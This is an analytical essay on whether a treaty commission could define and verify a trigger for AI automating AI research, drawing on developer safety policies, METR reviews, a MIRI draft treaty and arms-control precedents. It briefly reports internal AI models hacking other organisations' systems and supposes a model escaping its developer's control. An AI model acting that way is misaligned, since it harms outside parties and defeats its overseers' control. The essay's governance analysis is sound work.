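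The trigger would also have to measure how much of any acceleration AI caused. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, a simple calculation suggests that AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. The doubling would satisfy a clause that takes effect when "AI research moves twice as fast", but 1.8 would fall just short if the clause said "AI makes research move twice as fast".

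Extensive automation can also speed up research only modestly. If a project takes 100 days, 50 of them for human work and 50 for waiting while computers run experiments, and AI does all the human work ten times as fast, the project still takes 55 days. Research then moves only 1.8 times as fast.

Experts disagree widely about the size of this effect. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that its staff would need a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted this as a roughly fortyfold gain. The post's own guess was that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would be enough, and it said another group's forecasting model implied about eightfold. A commission could not settle this disagreement by consulting a definition, and until someone measured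 the effect, each party could pick the estimate that suited it.

### Which systems count

Developers use models they have not released to the public. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) describes an unreleased "Model 2" that surpassed Mythos 5, until then Anthropic's most capable disclosed model. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had barely changed apart from one jump, but that this is hard to defend once Anthropic's internal models are included. A trigger that counted only released systems would miss the ones most likely to be doing the research, and a developer could delay the trigger by not releasing a model. But if internal systems counted, the other parties would have to rely on the developer to disclose them.

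### How developers apply their own thresholds

Several developers have already written triggers of this kind into their voluntary safety policies. How they apply these triggers is the closest thing to a record of how "AI research automation" is interpreted, although each developer interprets only its own wording.

Between them, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used assistance, automation and speed as tests of AI's effect on AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reached the lower one if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The upper one required fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of model arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. The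 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one level for AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both relied heavily on task-based tests in 2025. OpenAI checked, among other things, whether models could reproduce code changes its staff had made. Google DeepMind used research engineering problems that human experts had also attempted. Neither company found that year that a model had reached the levels the company had set.

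In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met a separate goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. In the same announcement, it defined the term as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition is reasonable, and "under human direction" fits the evidence that people often had to step in. But OpenAI set the goal, defined it, and used its own measurements to declare it met.

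Anthropic's threshold has the fullest public history. Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company admitted that its earlier capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. The new threshold concerned AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers soon noticed that this was also ambiguous, because it could mean that AI doubled the rate at which models improved or that it doubled researchers' productivity.

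On 2 April Anthropic issued version 3.1, which clarified that it meant the rate at which models improved. The company said this did not significantly change the policy's substance. It was probably the more natural reading of "AI progress", but the choice of reading could affect whether the threshold had been met. tokenfeed reported that 130 Anthropic employees, surveyed later that spring, estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. On the productivity reading, even half that gain would have met the threshold. In treaty terms, version 3.1 was more like a unilateral statement than an agreed one, and it took just over five weeks because Anthropic didn't need anyone else's consent.

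Staff surveys are weak evidence. Anthropic's February risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. A forum thread, *wunan's shortform*, discusses an earlier Anthropic survey in which heavy users reported a median speedup of two times and a mean of over three times. One commenter didn't believe the result because a METR study had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

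*The audits behind Claude Opus 5's numbers* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 to be about as good at AI research as Mythos 5 and below the threshold. By August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored so well that the tests could no longer show how far the models were from the threshold.

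Anthropic's August risk report defined the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". SiliconANGLE reported that the company still believed it had not met this threshold but was less confident than before. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), yet the company did not believe its research was moving twice as fast. These findings are compatible, but a treaty that measured both the share of code written by AI and the pace of research would need a rule for deciding between them.

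METR staff also read a private version of the August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

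In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have "already been crossed". Anthropic and METR had looked at much of the same evidence, but the estimate was so uncertain and so close to the threshold that either judgment was defensible.

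A developer's interests can conflict. A company selling shares may want investors to know that AI writes nearly all its code, but it may also prefer not to cross a threshold that brings extra duties. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the August report, Mowshowitz expected that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expected developers to take precautions with an obviously risky model that had not technically crossed. The second practice is good for safety, but neither would reassure a rival government trying to rely on the threshold as written.

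METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster. That was a legitimate concern, much like the one behind the American refusal in the 1980s to tell the Soviets which telemetry channels mattered, but the redactions left outsiders in a position similar to the Soviets'. They could read that METR disagreed with Anthropic but not most of its reasons, and Anthropic still decided whether the threshold had been met.

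## Proposals for an AI treaty body, and precedents for stronger powers

Governments that agreed to limit one another's AI would need a shared way to settle questions about thresholds, because they could not leave each developer to judge its own. Several published proposals would give that job to an international body, though no government has adopted any of them. Some of the proposals would also let the body change the treaty's terms for every member. Treaties on ozone and chemical weapons already allow something similar within limits.

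### A body that could redefine restricted research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. The treaty would forbid any country to develop artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty has no AI research automation trigger, because they want to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. After that point, they argue, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

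The draft's main limits are numerical. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of training) and requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

These numbers would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. The draft therefore restricts research too, but it has to define those restrictions in words rather than numbers.

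Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. This includes the design of better AI chips, and training methods that would "significantly" increase a general-purpose model's abilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing power needed to build one. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. A method that cut the computing power needed by 90 percent would presumably count as dramatic, but a 20 percent cut might not.

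A Research Controls division within a larger Coalition Technical Body would handle such questions. It would have a representative from each party and would classify restricted research as either prohibited or "controlled", meaning allowed under monitoring. The division could "interpret and clarify" the categories of restricted research and the line between controlled and prohibited work, and it could also change both.

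Researchers and companies could put questions to the division, whereas the US-Soviet and US-Russian commissions dealt only with governments. Suppose a laboratory wanted to let AI agents search for better training methods for a medical model. It could ask in advance whether this was application research or actually a general improvement. The division would be interpreting the existing category if it answered that the work was legal as long as the methods were used only in medicine, but it would probably be modifying the category if it decided that all automated searches for training methods were now prohibited.

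Scher and colleagues point to American nuclear secrecy as a precedent for this role. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private researcher, unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it. Officials therefore had to keep deciding which information the rule covered. This is a good precedent for the daily work but a weaker one for the politics, because an American agency can rely on American law to enforce its decisions and doesn't need a rival government's agreement.

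### Who could block a change

An Executive Council would supervise the technical body. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus. Each member could also veto the technical body's decisions. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) still describes a council that acts unanimously.

If waiting posed a security risk, the technical body's Director-General could immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. No joint commission has had this power. It would let one official bind both great powers for a month without asking either, although the council would have appointed that official and could recall them. The draft doesn't specify whether a member could veto the change during those 30 days, or whether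 the Director-General could reissue it once it lapsed.

The ordinary procedure is less clear. Article VIII refers changes in the research definitions to the process in Article III. But Article VIII is not on Article III's list of articles whose technical definitions the body may propose to change, or on a similar list in Article XIV. This looks like an oversight, though treaty parties have argued over smaller gaps.

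A second inconsistency is that the technical body "proposes" changes under Article III, but under Article XIV it may make changes itself, subject to a veto. If a council member does nothing, a proposal that needs approval would fail, but a change that stands unless vetoed would take effect. START's commission had a written rule on when silence counted as consent, and this body would need one too.

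Interpretations would get less scrutiny than modifications, since only modifications have to go through Article III. The draft also has no voting rule for the representatives in the Research Controls division. A council member could presumably veto an interpretation as a decision of the technical body, but only if that member noticed the interpretation. A series of strict or generous answers to researchers could change the practical meaning of "restricted research" without a formal modification.

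If a party objected to another's conduct, including in "ambiguous situations", the other would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but shortened its ten-day limit because AI moves faster. The council could then rule on the case. It could require more monitoring, make a party give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which might include military strikes.

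These provisions do not exclude an accused member from the council's decision, so the council could not find the United States or China in breach without that country's consent. The other parties would have no such protection. They would have even less say over amendments, which take effect for everyone once the council agrees. Scher and colleagues write that major revisions "require substantial support from the parties", but their text requires only the council's support.

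A party that disliked an amendment could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large AI chip clusters first. The US Senate, which insisted on voting on the 1997 missile defence agreements, would probably have trouble approving these terms in advance, because the president could then agree with China to rewrite the treaty's main articles without returning to the Senate.

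A related draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a halt. Article VIII of this draft gives a research division the same powers to interpret and modify. It also restricts more research, because it covers any improvement, significant or not, in the methods for creating frontier models. That leaves less to interpret but forbids more harmless work. The council in Article III is also very different.

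| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Confirming a changed definition | Consensus | Consensus if possible within 24 hours, then a majority of members present and voting |
| Can the United States or China block it alone? | Yes | No |
| Emergency changes | Immediate, for 30 days | Immediate, for 30 days |
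| Supplementary rules | Left largely to annexes not yet written | All parties revise the annexes on the council's recommendation |

The second council needs ten members for a quorum. If only ten attended and all voted, six votes could change the definition of restricted research for every party, even if the United States and China both opposed the change. Under the first draft, neither country could be outvoted, but either could block updates needed to keep the definition current with the technology.

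Scher and colleagues write that past agreements show that a mechanism is feasible but don't guarantee that it will work for AI. They also acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

### Who decides in two other proposals

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would require rigorous oversight of AI development above a computing threshold. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if its specialists, rather than a council of governments, judged the risks unacceptable.

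"Unacceptable" is a qualitative term, and the institutes would have to apply it with imperfect tools. Scholefield and colleagues describe the testing of AI models as immature, and quote the UK's institute as warning that tests cannot certify a system as safe. If an institute ordered a pause, the developer's government could therefore reasonably contest its judgment.

In the other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, governments usually keep more control. One would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the computing threshold. A year is a long interval for AI, and Scholefield and colleagues also cite researchers who think such thresholds may need revising every couple of months.

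*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, when to relax limits. Under Finke's plan, the parties accept a five-year cap on training and set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. The parties must agree to the conditions, and the organisation later determines whether they have been met. Finke expects some governments to worry more about AI than others, and thinks that requiring the parties' agreement would prevent conditions that are too lax or too strict.

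Finke also considers letting a council of experts decide when AI is safe enough. Governments might refuse to join because the council could weigh the risks differently, for example by caring less about unemployment than they do. A narrower mandate could help, in which governments choose the specific safety problems that matter and the experts judge only whether researchers have solved them.

The two plans also differ in what happens when the parties can't agree. In the MIRI draft, the existing restrictions continue. In Finke's plan, if the parties haven't accepted any conditions after five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it. If they can't agree on an extension, the limits presumably expire. A government that wanted to resume unrestricted development could then do so by rejecting every proposed condition.

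### How the ozone treaty tightens its limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is probably the best-known treaty under which a majority can impose stricter obligations on all parties. Under Article 2(9), the parties can adjust how much of a listed chemical they may produce or consume and when they must phase it out. An adjustment binds every party without ratification, normally six months after the UN notifies them of it.

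A party has to circulate its proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote, and the proposal then needs three majorities:

- two-thirds of all parties present and voting
- more than half of the developing countries present and voting
- more than half of the other countries present and voting

If 130 developing and 50 developed countries vote, an adjustment needs 120 votes in total, including at least 66 from developing countries and 26 from developed ones. The 130 developing countries could not pass an adjustment alone, even though they would have more than two-thirds of the votes.

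The original 1987 rule protected the largest users of the chemicals in another way, by requiring the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. The parties agreed on the present rule in 1990, when they were trying to bring in more developing countries and created a fund to help those countries pay for substitutes.

Governments had other reasons to accept the procedure. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole only in 1985, and the negotiators knew that their first limits might be too weak. The protocol required regular scientific assessments, so later changes would have a shared factual basis. A country could also leave with a year's notice once the main limits had bound it for four years.

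The parties soon used this power to tighten the limits on the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The 1987 text required countries to halve their use of these chemicals by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. They have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so no country has yet had to accept one after losing a vote, though the possibility of a vote may have made holdouts more willing to compromise.

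Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the protocol's lists. The parties needed the Kigali Amendment of 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, and the US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. The ozone treaty thus lets a majority change the size and timing of cuts, but not which chemicals the treaty covers. The MIRI draft would go further, because its technical body could change which research the treaty restricts.

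American courts have been wary of enforcing decisions by treaty parties. The protocol let its parties decide by consensus how much of the pesticide methyl bromide countries could keep using for critical purposes. An environmental group sued the US government for allowing more than those decisions permitted. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. The court thought that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional problems, since an international body would be making rules for Americans without Congress. The case concerned exemptions rather than adjustments, but an AI treaty body could expect similar lawsuits.

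### Two ways to change the chemical weapons rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. Article XV makes this list easier to change than the treaty itself. Scher and colleagues cite this distinction and suggest that their draft could do the same.

To change the list, a member state sends a proposal to the Director-General of the convention's organisation, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The 41-member Executive Council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends the change and no member state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. It normally takes effect for all member states 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. Even without an objection, the process can take about 14 months.

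An objection sends the decision on the proposal to the conference of all members, which tries to reach consensus. If it fails, its chair delays the vote by 24 hours for further talks, after which a two-thirds majority of members present and voting can decide. The If Anyone Builds It draft has a similar 24-hour rule but requires only a simple majority.

Members first used the procedure to change the list after the 2018 attack with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of Novichok chemicals in October 2018. Russia, which denied responsibility for the attack, then made its own proposal. The conference adopted the joint proposal and a revised version of the Russian one by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

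This worked despite a bitter dispute, partly because each side got something onto the list. The stakes were also lower than they look, because the convention already prohibited using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it was listed. Listing the Novichoks only added strict limits on making them and duties to declare them. Governments could accept the simplified procedure because it covers technical and administrative matters and leaves the main prohibitions alone.

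In 2021 the conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members interpreted the phrase "law enforcement" by majority vote. The convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement but does not define the term. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Australia, Switzerland, the United States and others wanted the members to agree that law enforcement did not include spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system. They argued that nobody can control the dose of a sprayed chemical, so an amount that knocks out one person may kill another.

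The conference adopted this understanding on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. Only yes and no votes count towards the two-thirds majority, so supporters needed 64 of 95 votes. If abstentions had counted, they would have needed 86 of 128, one more than they got.

The supporters could not have made this change as an amendment, because a single vote against an amendment at the amendment conference defeats it, and ten members opposed the 2021 decision. A state on the losing side could therefore argue that the majority had narrowed a permission in the treaty by calling the change an interpretation. The supporters' best answer is that "law enforcement" was always vague, and that a method likely to kill hostages never fitted the term well.

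The decision's legal force is uncertain. Under the Vienna Convention, a later agreement on a treaty's meaning must be between the parties, and ten of them opposed this decision. In a 2014 case about Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice refused to treat resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as agreements of this kind, because some members, including Japan, had not supported them. The 2021 vote still makes it harder for a government to defend using such chemicals, but it is probably a weaker interpretation than a text that two commissioners sign for a treaty's only two parties.

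The majority accepted the understanding because it was narrow. It covered aerosols and one class of chemicals, but not tear gas or other riot control agents. Most supporters did not want to use the forbidden method, so they gave up very little.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have no AI treaty to interpret, but they have started a dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The first round of the dialogue took place in September 2026 as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington for a summit that ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

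*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' separate accounts of what they agreed. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", with the next exchange "in November 2026". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the two versions probably mean the same thing. But many researchers, including Scher and colleagues, use the term only for AI far beyond human ability. A later government that read the American version in that sense could conclude that the channel covered almost nothing.

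Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave more detail on 10 November, before a meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plans included no commitment to slow AI development.

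It is not clear whether the November exchange took place. On 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit that brought the presidents to Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due that month. The two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after one.

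Washington and Beijing could soon disagree about what counts as "serious". In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked into other organisations' systems. If a Chinese model did the same to a company in a third country and caused little damage, Beijing might see no reason to call Washington. Washington might think that any model escaping its developer's control was serious, whatever the damage. The announced terms don't give officials on the channel the authority to settle such a disagreement.

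The dialogue doesn't have that authority either. Its announced purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and it has no treaty terms to interpret. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson also described it as "communication and exchanges" and said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI globally. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they created the SCC, but never used it to interpret a treaty.

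The two governments could still begin to define terms in the dialogue. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, proposed that they agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require future steps to slow development. The phrase came from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which wanted the Americans to distinguish genuine threats from "merely technological competition". The think tank's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended starting with a narrow definition that the two sides could expand over time.

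It also proposed an "AI red phone", a regular working group, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint presidential statement. The incident channel is similar to the red phone, but the September announcements did not define a genuine security threat.

Starting narrowly is sensible because the two sides disagree about so much else. They might first agree that a threat exists when a model escapes its developer's control and attacks critical infrastructure in the other country. Neither side would have to concede anything about export controls or the copying of American models. A working group could later add models that have shown they can do this but have not done it.

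Widening the definition would be harder than writing it. Each addition would need both governments to agree again, and by then one of them might have a model that the wider definition would catch. If the definition were in a political declaration, the two governments could add to it whenever they liked. But if a ratified treaty required them to slow development when the narrow definition was met, widening it would impose new duties, and the US Senate could reasonably call that an amendment. The negotiators could reduce this problem by including a procedure for widening the definition in the treaty before the Senate voted, as the ozone negotiators did with adjustments.

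## Could a joint commission define the trigger?

A joint commission could probably define "AI systems perform most of the work of AI research", using the 1978 statement on "tested in an ABM mode" as a model. Getting two rival governments to apply the definition would be harder than it was for missile radars, more because of problems with evidence and incentives than because of the wording.

### An illustrative agreed statement

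The text below is an invention that copies the structure of the 1978 statement. No government or organisation has proposed it.

1. "AI research" means work whose purpose is to make general-purpose AI models more capable or cheaper to build.
2. The parties will judge each developer separately, using the four tests in the table. AI systems perform "most" of the work if a developer meets at least three of the tests over six months.
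3. Work on an application, such as medical diagnosis, does not count if the developer uses the results only for that application. Safety testing does not count if the developer uses the results only to judge safety.
4. If a developer adopts a research method that the tests do not fit, the parties will discuss and agree on how to count it.
5. Each government will give the commission figures for its developers every six months, and will notify it within 30 days if a developer meets any of the tests.
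6. The parties will take doubtful cases to the commission and resolve them on a mutually acceptable basis.

| Kind of work | AI systems perform it if |
|---|---|
| Engineering | They complete more than half of the tasks on an agreed list without a person stepping in |
| Running experiments | They start, monitor and stop the experiments that use more than half of the computing power |
| Analysis | They analyse most of the results, and people act on the analyses without redoing them |
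| Choosing experiments | They propose the experiments that use more than half of the computing power, and people accept nearly all of the proposals unchanged |

The word "only" in point 3, which comes from the 1978 exemption for instrumentation radars, stops a developer from calling a project medical research and then using what it learns to train its next general-purpose model. Point 4 corresponds to the 1978 clause on interceptors that might one day work without an ABM radar.

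The closest existing text is the AI research threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July. The company would meet the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, which the policy calls "dramatic acceleration". A doubling counts only if automation plausibly explains much of it, rather than extra staff, computing power or general productivity.

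The policy includes a worked example. If better algorithms and more computing power normally improve models ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). This is more precise than most treaty language, but Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the threshold. The sample trigger refers to who does the work, so the invented statement measures that instead of how fast the work goes.

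### Two hard cases

Suppose AI systems write 95 percent of a laboratory's code and run nearly all its experiments, while people choose the experiments and interpret the results. The laboratory meets the tests for engineering and for running experiments but not the other two, so the treaty's duties do not begin.

That result depends on giving the four kinds of work equal weight. The parties could instead weight them by how researchers divided their time before they had AI agents. If the split was, say, 45 percent engineering, 25 percent running experiments, 20 percent analysis and 10 percent choosing experiments, AI systems now perform 70 percent of the work and the duties begin. The purpose test does not help, because everybody agrees that the laboratory is doing AI research.

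Time weights fit the ordinary meaning of "most of the work" better, but there is a reason to treat the choice of experiments separately. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because computers can check the answers. It is harder to apply to choosing a new research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to show. People may therefore keep doing that part of the job long after the rest is automated, and a trigger that required automating it too could come very late.

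Equal weights are also easier to evade. If the staff began acting on AI analyses without redoing them, the laboratory would meet three tests. Its managers could prevent this by telling them to repeat one simple calculation from each analysis. The commission would then have to define "redoing", and it should expect a lot of similar work.

In the other case, a developer sets up an AI system to generate thousands of small changes to a training method overnight, try them all on eight chips and keep the best. No person or AI system chooses the individual experiments in the usual sense. This looks like a new method under point 4, and on the 1978 pattern the parties would have to agree before they could count it. A government that did not want the duties to begin could delay them by prolonging the talks. Negotiators could prevent this with an interim rule, like the one in START for unfamiliar missile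 designs, that counts automated searches as AI work until the parties agree otherwise.

Even then, the search would barely affect the totals, because eight chips are a tiny part of a large developer's computing power, but it could still matter a great deal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them using less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. A test based on computing power would largely miss such research, and a test that counted experiments would include so many thousands of trivial ones that the important ones would be hard to find.

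### How fast the commission would have to work

Applying the missile commissions' methods to AI relies on an analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw similar analogies. Critics of such comparisons point out that AI is a general-purpose technology that is hard to detect, changes quickly and unpredictably, and is developed largely by private companies, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that learning why a nuclear method would fail for AI is useful.

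The speed of change is the easiest of these to quantify. The Americans raised the SA-5 radar at a special SCC session in early 1975, and the commissioners initialled the definition in November 1978, about 45 months later. According to Kinniment and colleagues, AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double 12.5 times in 45 months, growing about 5,800-fold.

| Interval | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
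|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's clarification of its own threshold, 2026 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 times |
| From the 1997 Helsinki bargain to finished texts | 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 times |
| Between half-yearly SCC sessions | 6 | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| SCC's first session to signed dismantling procedures, 1973–1974 | 13 | 3.6 | 12 times |
| Definition of "tested in an ABM mode" | 45 | 12.5 | 5,800 times |

The bottom row assumes that the doubling time stays the same for almost four years, and is not a forecast. Multiplying the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 by 5,800 gives tasks of about 156,000 hours, or 78 years of full-time work for one person, and nobody can test a model on tasks that long. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time never moved by as much as 10 percent.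 But a doubling time 10 percent longer would cut the growth over 45 months from 5,800 times to about 2,600 times, and one 10 percent shorter would raise it to about 15,000 times.

The horizons are less certain than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the variation between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's rate, that is a little over four months of progress. A treaty that used a fixed horizon as its trigger could therefore take effect four months early or late because METR had recruited unusually slow or fast people.

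Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

There is also a dispute about whether benchmark horizons apply to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google, at an 80 percent success rate. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's doubling rate, real work would be about 18 months behind the benchmarks. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing more slowly, which would make the delay longer.

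The trend has to hold for only six months, though, to produce a threefold increase between half-yearly sessions. Because the invented statement measures work over six months, by the time the commissioners had figures to discuss, the laboratories would be using noticeably better models than the ones those figures covered.

Still, the SCC was not drafting for all 45 months, because the issue had little urgency once the radar activity stopped. An AI commission could write its definition before anyone needed it. A rule based on AI's share of the work would also last longer than one based on a 40-hour time horizon, because it wouldn't become outdated each time the models improve.

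A single company can move faster than a commission. Anthropic revised its policy four times between 24 February and 8 July 2026, or about once every 34 days, but it didn't need any rival to agree. A commission could not match that, though it could have a technical group that met monthly. Time horizons would grow by about a fifth between meetings. The pace of AI progress is therefore a good reason not to leave doubtful cases to half-yearly sessions, but a weaker reason to think that the parties couldn't agree on a definition.

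### Seeing inside a laboratory

The Americans watched the SA-5 radar from outside the Soviet Union. Most of the events in the 1978 definition, such as launching an interceptor or tracking a missile, were ones the other side's sensors might detect. A satellite can find a large data centre, but not whether a person or an AI system chose the experiments running there.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. It gives the example of the INF Treaty, under which inspectors told types of missile apart by the neutrons they gave off. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent for predicting harmful behaviour. Research automation is easier to measure than future harm because it leaves records once it has happened, but those records belong to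 the developer.

There is no shortage of ideas for getting at them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, and a single one of its sources lists up to a hundred. Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, catalogues 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research. The paper is about catching forbidden research, not measuring how much of the permitted kind AI does, but several of the methods would work for both:

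- AI systems could review a developer's code and experiment logs and report only the findings that matter for the treaty.
- Auditors could work inside a developer full time, as US nuclear regulators have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
- Inspectors could interview staff, a right that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors at chemical plants.
- Several employees from different divisions could sign regular statements about what the developer was doing.

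Signed statements take little effort, but Scher thinks they would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Code review requires someone to confirm that the developer has handed over all its code and that the AI reviewer is competent and hasn't been tricked.

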